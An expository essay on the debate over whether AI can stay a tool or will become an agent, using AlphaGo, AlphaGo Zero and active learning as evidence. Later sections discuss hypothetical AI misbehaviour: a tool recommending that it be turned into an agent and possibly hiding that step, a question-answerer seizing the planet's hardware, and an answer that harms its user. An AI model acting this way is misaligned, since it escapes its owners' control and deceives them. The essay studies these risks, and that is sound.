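# AlphaGo and game-playing reinforcement learning in the debate over tool AI and agent AI

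## Tools, agents and services, and how AlphaGo learned to play

A tool AI computes and displays answers or options and leaves every action to a person, while an agent AI selects actions and carries them out itself. Since 2011, writers on AI safety have argued over whether people could keep very capable AI as a tool, or whether agents would be so much more useful that hardly anyone would keep using tools.

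Much of the evidence in the debate over tool AI and agent AI comes from board games. AlphaGo, a Go program built by Google's DeepMind, learned from records of human games and then from games against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation. The essayist Gwern Branwen cites AlphaGo to argue that agents will outcompete tools. The engineer Eric Drexler, who pictures advanced AI as a pool of services, treats such programs as products that each do one bounded job. Both readings depend on details of how the program learned, and both follow an earlier exchange about what a tool is.

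### Karnofsky's distinction

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky worked at GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Institute used the term for a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. It expected such a machine to maximise a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and concluded that the first AGI should have a utility function that agrees with what humans want.

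In a phone call with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Institute, Karnofsky asked why a computer that could calculate the results of different actions could not simply report them. They continued the discussion by email (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), and Karnofsky wrote a few lines of code there for what he called the "Google Maps AGI". The program turns the user's request into a scoring rule, predicts the outcome of every possible action from a fixed body of data, and scores each outcome. It then reports the highest-scoring action to the user.

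A year later, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky described the idea as two sets of instructions. Both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the existing data. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions scored well. Programmers can add either second step if they can separate it from the calculation, and Karnofsky thought that most or all modern software permits this.

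Karnofsky's main example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings to get another. His list of similar software also included Rybka, a chess engine. Such an engine ranks the possible moves in a position. A player can study the ranking and ignore it, or a programmer can have the top move played automatically. Karnofsky noted that IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in an agent mode, but could also list its candidate answers with a score beside each.

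Karnofsky's safety argument is that neither the second step nor any other part of the tool's instructions tells it to bring about a high value of P in the world. He therefore saw no reason to expect it to mislead the user about its results. It might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but that is an ordinary error that the user can catch. He distinguished his tool, which has no goals of its own, from "Oracle AI", which he had seen the Institute discuss as a system that does have goals and that people lock in a box and question.

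In the emails with Tallinn, he agreed that a superhuman predictor, though a tool, would be enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He worried about a greedy or malicious owner, and he thought that research on a machine's utility function would do nothing to reduce that danger.

Tallinn suggested that it would be trivial to turn the tool into an agent by adding a main loop that repeatedly queries the predictor and carries out whatever scores best. Karnofsky replied "Probably though not definitely". Tallinn also pointed out that groups with competing systems would be under strong pressure to reduce the time their systems spent waiting for human instructions. Karnofsky agreed but thought this hardly relevant, because he expected the first group with such a predictor to gain a decisive advantage whether or not it removed the human step. In the 2012 post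 he added that a programmer who released an agent to win a race would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that the remedy was security against such people.

Separability therefore supports Karnofsky's argument less than it first appears to. If a programmer can turn an agent into a tool by changing the last line, another programmer can change it back. The two-step picture shows that a tool is available wherever the steps can be separated. Whether people would keep using it depends on what they give up by keeping the human step, and in the 2012 post Karnofsky offers little on this beyond the observation that software mostly works that way already.

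### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's best-known researcher, had already written an essay on whether an AI that only answers questions could do without goals. The closing part of Karnofsky's objection, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, quotes that essay. Yudkowsky argued in it that such an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because finding a very good answer among all possible answers itself requires optimisation. Karnofsky called the passage vague and thought it did not address his comparison with existing software.

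Yudkowsky's full reply, later in 2012, was more specific and began with the loop over "all possible actions". Google Maps does not check every route, and no planner for hard problems could check every plan. Such a planner has to use shortcuts, so the plan it returns depends on which kinds of plan the shortcuts reach as well as on the user's goal. He used the Rubik's Cube to show how difficult the step called "predict" could be. Mathematicians and programmers took about thirty years to show that any position can be solved in 20 moves or fewer and that some need all 20, and they did it by inventing new algorithms and running them on computers. A tool that improved on such results would, unlike a route planner, have to do original research and write its own programs.

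The reporting step also worried Yudkowsky. The chess computer Deep Blue's true reason for recommending a pawn move is a tree of billions of move sequences. If a tool proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, no human could confirm that the protein would fold as the tool predicted. Requiring that the user understand the plan would make the user's state of mind one of the things the program optimises, and Yudkowsky borrowed a grim example from a commenter to show where this can lead. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he despairs and kills himself. The report was accurate, and the disease is gone at no cost. Yudkowsky wanted to show that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase that leaves the algorithm unspecified, not to predict this particular failure.

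Karnofsky had expected AI to develop as a tool because software usually advises people. In the short passage of his reply that matters most for the later debate, Yudkowsky asked readers to look for counterexamples in ordinary software. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's permission. A car adjusts its fuel mix and applies stability control, factory robots move without a worker approving each motion, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He argued that people notice the software they interact with and overlook the much larger amount that runs without them. Engineers leave people out of the process when the drawbacks of human advice outweigh its benefits.

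These examples are good evidence about decisions that are fast, frequent and narrow. They are much weaker evidence about the sort of plan Karnofsky had in mind, such as one to cure a disease or run a company, where a day's delay for human review might matter little compared with the harm from a mistake. Yudkowsky allowed that a planning tool might prove the best design for AGI, but said that choosing that design and making it work as intended would take nearly the same expertise as building a safe agent. In the comments, Karnofsky answered that software developers had repeatedly managed to make complicated programs intelligible to users. Yudkowsky replied that the winning entry in Netflix's film-recommendation contest, a blend of 107 algorithms, was much harder to explain than a map. Karnofsky guessed that its engineers had good displays for seeing why it recommended a film, but neither had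 evidence on the point, and they did not settle it.

### Where services fit

In Drexler's model, an AI service is a system that delivers a bounded result for a task, using bounded time and resources. Such a system can be either a tool or an agent. He calls a world in which general intelligence consists of a growing pool of these services, including services that develop new ones, comprehensive AI services (CAIS).

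Tools and services overlap, but a tool is defined by who acts and a service by how far its job extends. Google Maps is both when it displays a route. The stability control in Yudkowsky's example brakes a wheel without consulting the driver, so it is not a tool, but it is a service because it performs one task within narrow limits. A system with an open-ended mandate to operate in the world, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a sovereign, is an agent and not a service. Tallinn mentioned such a system to Karnofsky in 2011.

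A system intended as a tool can also lack the bounds that a service has. Tallinn worried about a question-answering system that turns the entire planet into computing hardware to work out a hard answer. By that stage the system is no longer a tool, but a limit on resources, which is part of the definition of a service, would have prevented the disaster. Evidence that a system acts for itself therefore counts against the claim that it is a tool, but leaves open whether it is a service.

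### How AlphaGo learned

Go is a game with few rules in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimate that a typical position has about 250 legal moves and a typical game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. That gives roughly 10 to the power of 360 sequences of moves. A program can examine only a tiny fraction of them, so it needs a way to pick out the moves worth considering and a way to judge a position without playing it to the end.

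The AlphaGo paper includes a position from an informal game between AlphaGo and Fan Hui, the European champion. AlphaGo is playing black and moves next. This position illustrates what each part of the program does.

DeepMind first trained a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical weights, to imitate human Go players. It used supervised learning, which means training a model to reproduce labelled examples. Each example was a board position, labelled with the move a human player had made in it. The team took 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server, and adjusted the weights to raise the probability the network gave to the human move. The result was a policy network, which gives each possible move a probability. On positions not used in training, the move it rated most probable matched the human's 57% of the time.

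For the position against Fan Hui, the policy network gives substantial percentages to a handful of points and almost nothing to the rest of the board. Each percentage estimates how likely a good human player would be to move there, regardless of whether the move would help win the game. If the players on KGS shared a bad habit, the training treated that habit as correct.

**Self-play.** Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by letting it act and adjusting it according to the rewards that follow. DeepMind copied the policy network and had the copy play complete games. The reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given only at the end of the game. Training made the network's moves more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. A single game is poor evidence about any one move, since lost games can also contain good moves, but over many games the moves that tend to win become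 more probable.

At this stage, the system learned through self-play, generating its training games by playing earlier versions of itself. Silver and colleagues picked each opponent at random from these versions so that the current network did not learn merely to exploit its own latest weaknesses. No human had to supply correct moves at this stage, because training needed only the winner of each game, which the rules of Go determine.

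Researchers have since used a related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to train language models. The model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems, and the result of the check serves as the reward, as the outcome of the game did for AlphaGo.

The next stage produced a value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, and the network mostly memorised who had won. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so a thousand games provide far fewer independent examples than the number of positions suggests. The team therefore had the self-play network generate new games and took one position from each, 30 million in all. Trained on these, the value network did almost as well on new positions as on those it had trained on.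 For a position from the match against Fan Hui, it estimates the winning percentage after each of black's possible moves.

After training, AlphaGo chose its moves by Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which explores promising lines of play and averages their estimated results. Each simulation starts from the actual board and follows a line of imagined moves. At every step, it favours moves that have done well in earlier simulations, and it adds a bonus for moves that the policy network rated highly and the search has seldom tried. The bonus shrinks each time a move is tried, so the search keeps favouring a move only if its simulated results are good. The policy network used here was the one that had learned from human games.

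When the line reaches a position new to the search, AlphaGo evaluates it twice. The value network estimates the outcome, and a much cruder and faster policy plays the game out to the end. AlphaGo combines the two results and uses them to update the average for every move in the line. After many simulations, it plays the move that the search has visited most.

The paper shows all this for the Fan Hui position on annotated boards, which give the value network's estimates, the policy network's percentages, the share of simulations that went to each move, and the continuation that the search explored most. Fan Hui did not play the reply that the search had predicted, but he preferred it in his commentary after the game.

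Those boards are very close to what Karnofsky asked of a tool. They list the options with scores and show what is likely to follow, and a human player could study them and play elsewhere. In a match AlphaGo played the top choice itself, which made it an agent. So the finished program does have the two separable steps. They are harder to separate in training, because in the self-play stage the network learned by making its own moves and using the results, though only in simulated games.

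### The matches, and the end of the human games

Programmers measure strength in Go on the Elo scale, which comes from chess and converts game results into ratings. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 91%, and a 200-point lead gives about 75%.

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, the first time a program had defeated a human professional on the full-sized board. In March 2016 a stronger version played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in Seoul and won 4–1, losing only the fourth game. In a later tournament among programs, DeepMind rated the Fan Hui version at 3,144 and the Lee Sedol version at 3,739. That gap implies an expected score of about 97% for the later version against the earlier one, but ratings from games between programs are only a loose guide to strength against people.

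AlphaGo's training had been based on human games until 2017, when DeepMind removed them. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in announcing the new program, AlphaGo Zero, that human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable for some problems, and that AI researchers had long wanted to do without it. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of the game and random weights, so its first moves were random. It used one network instead of two to give both the move probabilities and the chance of winning, and it dropped the fast play-outs to the end of the game.

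The larger change was to use search during training. For each move in its training games, AlphaGo Zero ran a tree search of 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds. The search usually found better moves than the network alone would have picked. Training then adjusted the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its prediction of the winner closer to the actual result. The improved network made the next searches stronger, which gave it better moves to copy. The network still learned by imitation, but it imitated its own search instead of the human players that the original AlphaGo had imitated.

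After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. By 19 hours it showed a grasp of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations they had not known. It was late to understand "ladders", long capturing sequences that humans learn in their first lessons. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, DeepMind set it against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the time controls of the Seoul match, and it won all 100 games. A larger version, trained for about 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a similarly designed program that had used human data and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

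AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented at the end of 2017, used the same method to learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, from the rules and self-play alone. Chess was one of the examples Karnofsky had used in 2011, when he told Tallinn that one could in theory obtain a superhuman chess player by trial and error in a simulation, with no deep understanding of how to win. He said the programs that had surpassed people came much closer to "humans writing the right algorithm themselves". AlphaZero took the route he had described as theoretical. He had also said that he did not expect this kind of learning to lead to general intelligence, because it would need a perfect simulation of the entire real world, which he thought nobody could build. For a board game, the rules already are a perfect simulation, and a computer can run it millions of times in a few days.

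## The case that agents will outcompete tools

Karnofsky thought that trial and error could produce a superhuman chess player but probably not general intelligence. In 2016, the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Gwern Branwen argued nearly the opposite in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay he later revised. He holds that "every sufficiently hard problem becomes a reinforcement learning problem", so a system that learns to act will also end up better at answering questions.

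Gwern argues that agents are worth more to their owners than tools because they can carry out tasks themselves. He also argues that agents become more intelligent, because the methods that teach a system to act can also teach it what to compute, which data to learn from and which experiments to run. Tallinn had already made a version of the economic argument to Karnofsky. Someone could accept that argument and still use a tool for important questions, waiting longer for an equally good answer. But if Gwern is right that agents become more intelligent, the tool's answer will also be worse.

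Gwern's tool is more limited than Karnofsky's. Karnofsky asked only that the program report its best option instead of executing it, and said little about how it should learn to rank options. Gwern's tool is restricted to supervised or unsupervised learning (the latter means finding patterns in unlabelled data), and it also has no means of affecting the outside world. A Go program that learned by self-play and now only prints suggestions for a human player would satisfy Karnofsky's definition but not Gwern's. Gwern's best evidence concerns the limit on learning, but Karnofsky's safety argument depends mostly on the limit on acting.

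### What an owner gains when the system acts

The economic argument is that people want results, and a tool only helps them get there. A driver wants to be at the destination without having driven there, and Gwern regards good directions as a substitute for that. An investor would rather have the profit than a tip that is good for a few microseconds. On this view, someone will eventually sell the result itself. A person who must approve each step also limits how fast the rest of the process can go. Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the worry that many similar systems could fail together may delay the shift to agents, but he thinks the pressure to switch will always exist and that people will choose agents unless they are considerably worse. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same point more briefly in *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of their book *If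 Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it.

One of Gwern's examples is YouTube, which moved from predicting the next video a user would watch to choosing recommendations with a reinforcement learning algorithm called REINFORCE. In a May 2019 talk, the work's lead author called this the site's largest single launch improvement in two years and said the new system could lead users "toward a different state", while the old one recommended what was already familiar.

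YouTube's recommender is an awkward example for both sides. It counts as a tool if the test is who acts, because the viewer still decides what to click, and it improved by learning from outcomes without removing the person. But training favoured whatever recommendations had the desired effect on viewers. Karnofsky's safety argument depended on a tool having no instruction to bring about a result in the world, and this system learned to bring one about through the recommendations it showed.

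### Acting in order to learn

Gwern sorts the choices that can make a system more intelligent by where they occur. Some occur within a single computation, as when a program that classifies photographs spends most of its computation on an ambiguous part of the picture, or stops early on an easy one. During training, a program can choose which examples to study next, how large a correction to make after each error, and what new data to request. A classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat gains little from another dog. At the design stage, a program can test different numbers of layers and other settings that engineers would otherwise pick by hand. The last group consists of experiments and moves in an environment, and Gwern discusses AlphaGo in this group.

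Gwern describes the AlphaGo network that learned to predict human moves as a "pure supervised-learning Tool AI", and writes that self-play then "boosted it from professional player to superhuman level". He says this happened because self-play replaced the goal of matching human moves with the goal of winning, and because it took the networks into positions and tactics that the human records did not contain.

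The sentence omits that AlphaGo still relied on the network trained on human games for move suggestions in its matches, and that self-play mainly served to train the value network. AlphaGo Zero, a year later, fits his account better. How much strength self-play adds has to be measured, and his sentence includes no figures.

A system trained as an agent can also be used as a tool. Self-play improves the network's move probabilities, but a human player can still use them purely as advice. AlphaGo is therefore good evidence that practice improves a player, but much weaker evidence that the finished program must make its own moves. Gwern could reply that his claim about intelligence concerns practice. A developer who never lets the system act, even in a simulation, gives up the improvement, and a developer who does has an agent for as long as training lasts. That reply seems right, and it is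 a serious problem for anyone who wants to confine AI to supervised learning. It is a much smaller problem for Karnofsky, whose safeguard was that a human makes the final decision.

Gwern uses an imaginary Go program to explain why practice matters. Its programmers generate a huge number of random boards and evaluate each possible move by having random players finish the game. Almost none of these boards resembles a position from a real game, and the results show only how a move works out between players moving at random. Gwern expects the program to do much worse than one trained on human positions, which come from the tiny fraction of games worth studying. He concludes that a tool "cannot lift itself up by its bootstraps", because more data of the same kind mostly repeats the data it already has.

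The comparison between random data and human data does not by itself favor agents, because learning from human data is supervised learning. But an agent can produce better data when no human can supply it, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go. Its first games were as bad as the ones in Gwern's random collection, but it kept replacing them with better ones as it improved. A bad start does little harm if the data improve along with the player. Gwern makes the same point about a robot arm. A collection of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a program that studied it would have nothing to learn from, while one that tries its best attempt so far and adjusts can gradually learn to grip.

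A footnote in the essay describes another shortcoming of human game records. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, and the outcome depends on what lies far away in its path. Good players can see in advance who will win, so they rarely play out a losing ladder. In mirror Go, one player copies each of the opponent's moves on the opposite side of the board. Gwern writes that a network trained only on human games can have serious difficulty with either, because humans avoid such bad strategies, so the records don't show how to answer them. He says an agent is better off because exploration or training against adversaries will have forced it into those positions.

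He connects this to a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnall on how an imitator's errors accumulate. If an imitator makes a mistake on one move in 1,000 when the position looks familiar, it averages 0.1 mistakes over 100 familiar moves. But if the first mistake leads to unfamiliar positions in which every later move is also wrong, the average rises to about 5. In this worst case, the number of mistakes grows roughly with the square of the game's length, because a longer game has more chances for a first mistake and more moves left after it.

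The general argument is sound, but ladders are a questionable example because AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn them from self-play. A system that trains against itself sees the positions its own play produces, which can also leave gaps in what it learns, as researchers later found in strong Go programs.

### Choosing which questions to ask

Gwern's clearest numbers come from active learning, in which a program chooses which examples to have labeled. Suppose an engineer wants to find the load at which a component breaks, on a scale from 0 to 1, to within 0.001. The component always holds below this threshold and always breaks at or above it. Each test counts as one label.

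If the engineer tests random loads, most tests are soon wasted, because a test is informative only if it lands between the highest load known to be safe and the lowest load known to break the component. After n random tests, that gap is about 2/n wide on average. So 1,000 tests leave a gap of about 0.002, and its midpoint is within about 0.001 of the threshold. To be 95% sure that at least one test had landed in the 0.001 just above the threshold, the engineer would need about 3,000 tests.

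Now suppose the engineer can choose each load after seeing the last result, and the threshold is 0.3. The component breaks at 0.5, so the threshold is in the lower half. It holds at 0.25 and breaks at 0.375, which leaves the range from 0.25 to 0.375 after three tests. Each test halves the range, so after ten it is 1/1,024 wide, slightly less than 0.001. Finding the threshold to within a millionth would take 20 tests, compared with roughly a million random ones. The engineer needs fewer tests because each result guides the choice of the next load. Even an evenly spaced list of loads, written in advance, would need about 500 to find the threshold to within a thousandth.

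The method also works when a program can only pick from examples that already exist. In Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, the learner draws about as many unlabelled points as a supervised learner would need, sorts them along the line and searches for the place where the labels change. Steve Hanneke's *Activized Learning* (2011) gives an exact count. For this kind of problem, log₂(m) + 1 chosen labels are as useful as m random ones, so 11 can replace 1,000.

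Gwern calls the threshold a toy problem, and a small change to it can remove the advantage. Suppose a machine runs smoothly at every speed except within a band 0.001 wide, where it shakes itself apart. There are about 1,000 places where the band could be. A smooth run at one speed rules out only that place, so the engineer has to test about half of them to have an even chance of finding the band. Dasgupta proved that no way of choosing tests does substantially better on targets like this. If the band covers a tenth of the range, choosing tests helps again. It takes about ten random tests to find the band and roughly ten more to locate each edge precisely. The advantage can therefore be enormous or nonexistent, depending on the target. A rare weakness in a Go program may be like the narrow band, since self-play exposes it only if some game happens to reach it.

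The example is also weaker evidence for agents than it first seems, because with only ten tests, the program could display the load it recommends next and leave the engineer to run the test. That program would be a tool with the full benefit of bisection. Gwern could answer that few learning problems need only ten decisions. AlphaGo Zero needed millions of practice games, and nobody could have approved its choices in them one at a time. The active-learning example is good evidence that data a learner can choose are better than fixed data, but the case for letting the system carry out its choices itself depends on how many there are.

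### The superset argument

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can act as a tool by doing nothing except communicate, so its options include all of the tool's. Its best option therefore cannot be worse than the tool's best option, and it can do better when other actions help.

The comparison between agents and tools has an exact counterpart in active learning. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) compares active programs, which choose which examples to have labelled, with passive ones, which receive labels for a random sample. For every passive program, there is an active program that requests the same labels and then does whatever the passive one does. So the best active method never needs more labels in the worst case than the best passive one.

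The proof shows that agents are at least as good as tools, but to outcompete tools they must be better by a margin that people will pay for. Gwern acknowledges that a reader could accept the proof and still believe that agents and tools are equally intelligent. The evidence for such a margin has to come from his examples of learning through action.

The proof is also about the best behaviour available, which training may not find. Gwern therefore adds two conditions. The agent must have enough data to learn to stop acting where action does not help, and it must operate long enough for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses. For example, a program that can either list flights or book them would have to book some unwanted flights to learn from experience that it should list flights without booking them when a traveller's plans are uncertain.

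There are theoretical reasons to think that this kind of learning is inefficient. In supervised learning, a developer who does not know how complex a model a problem needs can fit several and compare them on the same labelled examples. A system that acts sees only the results of its own actions, so an action that tests one model may be useless for judging another. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, proved that when mistakes made during learning count, adapting to unknown complexity carries a polynomial overhead, compared with only a logarithmic one in supervised learning. To illustrate, the square root of a million is 1,000, while its base-2 logarithm is about 20. But when only the final choice counts, Zhu found that adapting adds only a modest overhead.

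AlphaGo Zero practised Go by playing millions of games against itself, and its mistakes used up only computing time. A program that practises by booking flights or trading shares loses money when it makes mistakes. The superset argument is therefore most convincing for problems that a computer can simulate, and weaker where an agent has to learn from mistakes that affect real people.

Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build, can take much more computation to train and may need more data. He answers that they eventually perform better than tools, and that this advantage will probably grow as hardware and datasets improve and the tasks become more valuable. That is a reasonable answer about cost, since computation has become cheaper, but it does not address risk, which the proof omits. By the same reasoning, a chess program with access to its owner's bank account is at least as good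 at chess as one without it, because it can ignore the account. That would be a poor reason to connect the account, because access itself creates the danger, and the proof assumes that an unused option does no harm.

His best reply on risk is that no single careful person decides whether agents get used. People want different things, and some will choose agents regardless. If those agents work better, their owners will beat everyone else in business or war, and cautious people will have to adopt agents too or lose. This may well be true, but it is no longer a proof about sets, because it depends on how large the advantage is and on whether laws and liability make owners pay for the harm their agents do.

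The superset argument is also a weaker case for removing people from decisions than Gwern's title suggests. An agent can ask a person before acting. If people know things that it does not, the best behaviour available to it may be to ask them often, in which case it would spend much of its time working as a tool.

### How much counts as an action

Many of Gwern's examples depend on a very wide use of the word "action". The clearest case is attention, a mechanism inside neural networks that sets how much weight each part of the input gets. A program translating a German sentence into English may need the verb early, although it comes at the end of the German sentence. Attention lets the program put most of the weight on that last word at that point. Gwern lists this among the actions internal to a computation and credits such mechanisms with many improvements in translation.

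If attention counts as an action, a translation program is partly an agent, even though it only prints a sentence for someone to read. Yet its developers can train the attention mechanism with the rest of the network on example translations, without reward or trial and error, which makes the program a tool by Gwern's own opening description. Counting attention as agency does credit agents with many successes, but Karnofsky could accept all of them, because he wanted a person to decide what happens in the world and had no objection to a program deciding which word to look at.

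Gwern answers that there is "no hard Cartesian boundary between an algorithm & its environment", only layers, and that the more layers a program can model and control, the more it can do. A classifier does better if it can choose where to look in a photograph, better again if it can choose its training photographs, and better still if it can search the internet for the most useful photograph. The benefit of choice doesn't obviously stop at any layer, and the same learning methods apply throughout. A developer who has gained from each step so far has a reason to take the next.

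The continuity is real, but the size of the gain at each step is an empirical question, and the gains could shrink as the risk grows. They shrink quickly in one of Gwern's own examples. When customers join queues at random, some queues become very long. If each customer instead compares two random queues and joins the shorter, the worst delays grow far more slowly with the number of queues, but comparing three or more adds little. Gwern uses this to show the value of choice, but it also shows that a very small amount of choice can provide almost all of the benefit. The pattern may not carry over to neural networks, but someone who wanted to keep AI systems narrow could take the example as encouragement to allow the inner choices and stop before the outer ones.

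Gwern also applies the wide definition to Google Maps, Karnofsky's model of a tool. So many drivers follow its directions that they change the traffic the program then measures. This can make traffic worse, because everyone may arrive later when each driver takes the route that is fastest for them alone. Gwern expects that Google also tests variations of the product on its users to increase usage, and he concludes that Google Maps is a "secret agent" whose real reward is traffic and advertising revenue. That description fits the whole arrangement of program, company and drivers better than it fits the route planner, and each driver can still ignore the directions. But Gwern's example shows, as Karnofsky's two lines of instructions do not, that a program can leave every action to people and still be part of a process that selects its answers according to what people will do with them.

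### Armstrong's argument from the best plan

The researcher Stuart Armstrong used a different argument to reach a conclusion that sounds like Gwern's. In *Tools want to become agents*, a short post that grew out of a discussion with Daniel Dewey, he imagines asking a tool for the best plan for achieving a goal with its owner's resources. A good plan uses those resources effectively, and they include money, energy and the AI itself, which may be more useful than all the rest. For almost any goal, then, the best plan would be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", and this plan gets better as the AI becomes more capable.

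The plan need not be this explicit. It might be a long, complicated scheme that turns the tool into an agent as a side effect, or copies the tool's software into another agent. It might also arrange for the owner to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

Gwern's argument concerns which systems people will build and buy, and it depends on competition or some advantage in learning. Armstrong's argument depends on neither, so it would apply even to the only AI in the world. It does require the tool to search through very broad plans and to represent itself as something those plans can use. AlphaGo meets neither condition, because it searches only legal moves in Go, and none of them can turn the program into another kind of system.

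One commenter under the post objected that people can tell a tool to do a finite task and then stop. If someone asks for a million paperclips and no more, a plan that creates an agent with a lasting interest in paperclips violates the instruction. Someone replied that "suggest a plan and stop" limits the tool's own computation but not what the plan describes, so the tool could stop on time after recommending an agent that never stops. The commenter answered that Google Maps doesn't give the route to Timbuktu when someone asks for the way to Tunbridge Wells. That is a fair description of software with a narrow set of possible answers, but a system that plans how to run a company would need a much wider one. A defender of the argument said that it certainly works in a toy setting, and that the real question is how closely actual systems resemble that setting.

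Even where the argument works, the tool only recommends that it be turned into an agent, and its owner can refuse. Armstrong adds that a tool might hide this part of the plan, depending on the preferences its programmers gave it. In a discussion of Karnofsky's 2012 post, under the heading *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a commenter argued that a tool would tend to optimise its answer separately from the way it presents the answer, so that the wording would not become a means to the goal. If programmers can maintain that separation, "turn me into an agent" appears openly at the top of the list with its likely consequences beside it. The owner then has to decide whether the extra performance is worth the loss of control, and Gwern predicts that enough owners will say yes.

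## The case that game-playing systems are bounded services

Gwern expects enough owners to give up control in exchange for better performance, but Eric Drexler doubts that they will have to choose between the two. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that services with limited jobs can together do everything people would want from a single general agent. He wrote the report between 2016 and 2018, while DeepMind was building AlphaGo's successors, and he treats reinforcement learning as one way to build services. On his view, AlphaGo's success shows how good a bounded product can become, but gives nobody a reason to build a system with an open-ended mandate.

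### What Drexler says about Go

Drexler says little about Go itself. He lists "beating Go masters" with translating languages, steering cars and recognising faces as services that AI already provides. Much later, he remarks that a world-beating Go system need not "know" that it is playing a game. He makes this point in a proposal for getting safe results from untrusted AI systems. Developers would have these systems compete to write the most compact program that can still learn a wide range of tasks. Knowledge of the outside world takes up space, so the competition would remove it. A program can learn Go, for example, without any facts about players or tournaments.

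The clearest statement of this case is *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2018), a London conference talk with the same title as the later report. Drexler called AlphaZero "superintelligent in the narrow domain of Go" and presented it as one piece of a superintelligence that was arriving gradually.

In these remarks he counts Go programs among the services but does not explain how learning by self-play fits the model. That explanation has to come from his general account of reinforcement learning, where his examples are Atari games, neural-network design and self-driving cars. He does not work through AlphaGo Zero there, but the account applies to it easily.

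### Learning and competence

People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for being able to solve hard problems. Drexler thinks that writers on superintelligence confuse these two abilities because humans have both. He imagines an expert who can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug or an injury. The expert learns nothing new but can still solve hard problems, and we would still recognise the expert's intelligence. AI developers routinely separate the two abilities when they train a system, stop the training, and release a version that does not change with use.

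The separation matters for safety because a system that keeps learning also keeps changing, so earlier test results may no longer hold. Developers can test a fixed version before they release it and replace it when it fails.

It also lets them pool experience. Drexler's main example is a fleet of self-driving cars that send their records to one development centre. A thousand cars gather experience a thousand times as fast as one car, and all of them can download the improved software. Suppose an unusual junction confuses the software, and engineers correct the fault before a second car meets it. Only one car in the thousand makes that mistake, so each car's chance of making it is 0.1%. The calculation depends on a quick repair, and the low rate offers little reassurance if the first mistake is catastrophic.

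AlphaGo Zero's training shows how much pooling experience from parallel games can matter. The system played 4.9 million games in 72 hours, or about 19 a second. At 0.4 seconds a move and 150 moves a game, each game took about a minute, so more than 1,000 must have been in progress at any moment. Playing them one after another would have taken about nine years.

A fixed system is not necessarily bounded. A program whose weights never change could still work towards a distant goal for as long as its owner left it running, especially if it could store notes for itself. The finished AlphaGo Zero is bounded because it can only make legal Go moves and because the game ends. Drexler's separation of learning from competence explains why developers can test a fixed program and rely on it to stay the same, but that separation does not limit the program's task.

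### AlphaGo Zero on three levels

Drexler objects to some AI safety arguments because they treat a reinforcement learning system as a single agent that wants reward. He says this merges the developers, the training system they build, and the agent that the training system produces. Each has a different job and a different measure of success.

DeepMind's researchers decided to train AlphaGo Zero without human games, designed its network and search, and made winning the game the measure of success. Drexler describes learning algorithms as competing for the approval of developers, who consider a method's novelty and promise as well as its performance. DeepMind's researchers relied on this kind of judgement, not on either program's reward signal, when they replaced the human-trained AlphaGo with AlphaGo Zero.

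The training system carried out the researchers' plan. One part of the code generated games, and another part, which made no moves itself, used them to adjust the network's weights. The system then generated more games with the new weights.

The training system gained nothing from a win, either. Drexler says that rewards guide training, and that training uses resources to run the agents that collect them. This is easy to check in self-play, where every game gives +1 to one side and −1 to the other, so the total was still zero after 4.9 million games. If the system's purpose had been to accumulate reward, it would have made no progress over those games, yet the player went from random moves to superhuman ones.

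The player that DeepMind matched against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol consisted of a trained network and a search program. During a game, the search collects statistics about the current position, which improve the choice of move but don't change the network's weights. The player receives no reward in a match. Unlike a person, who may learn something from a loss, it would start the next game with exactly the same weights.

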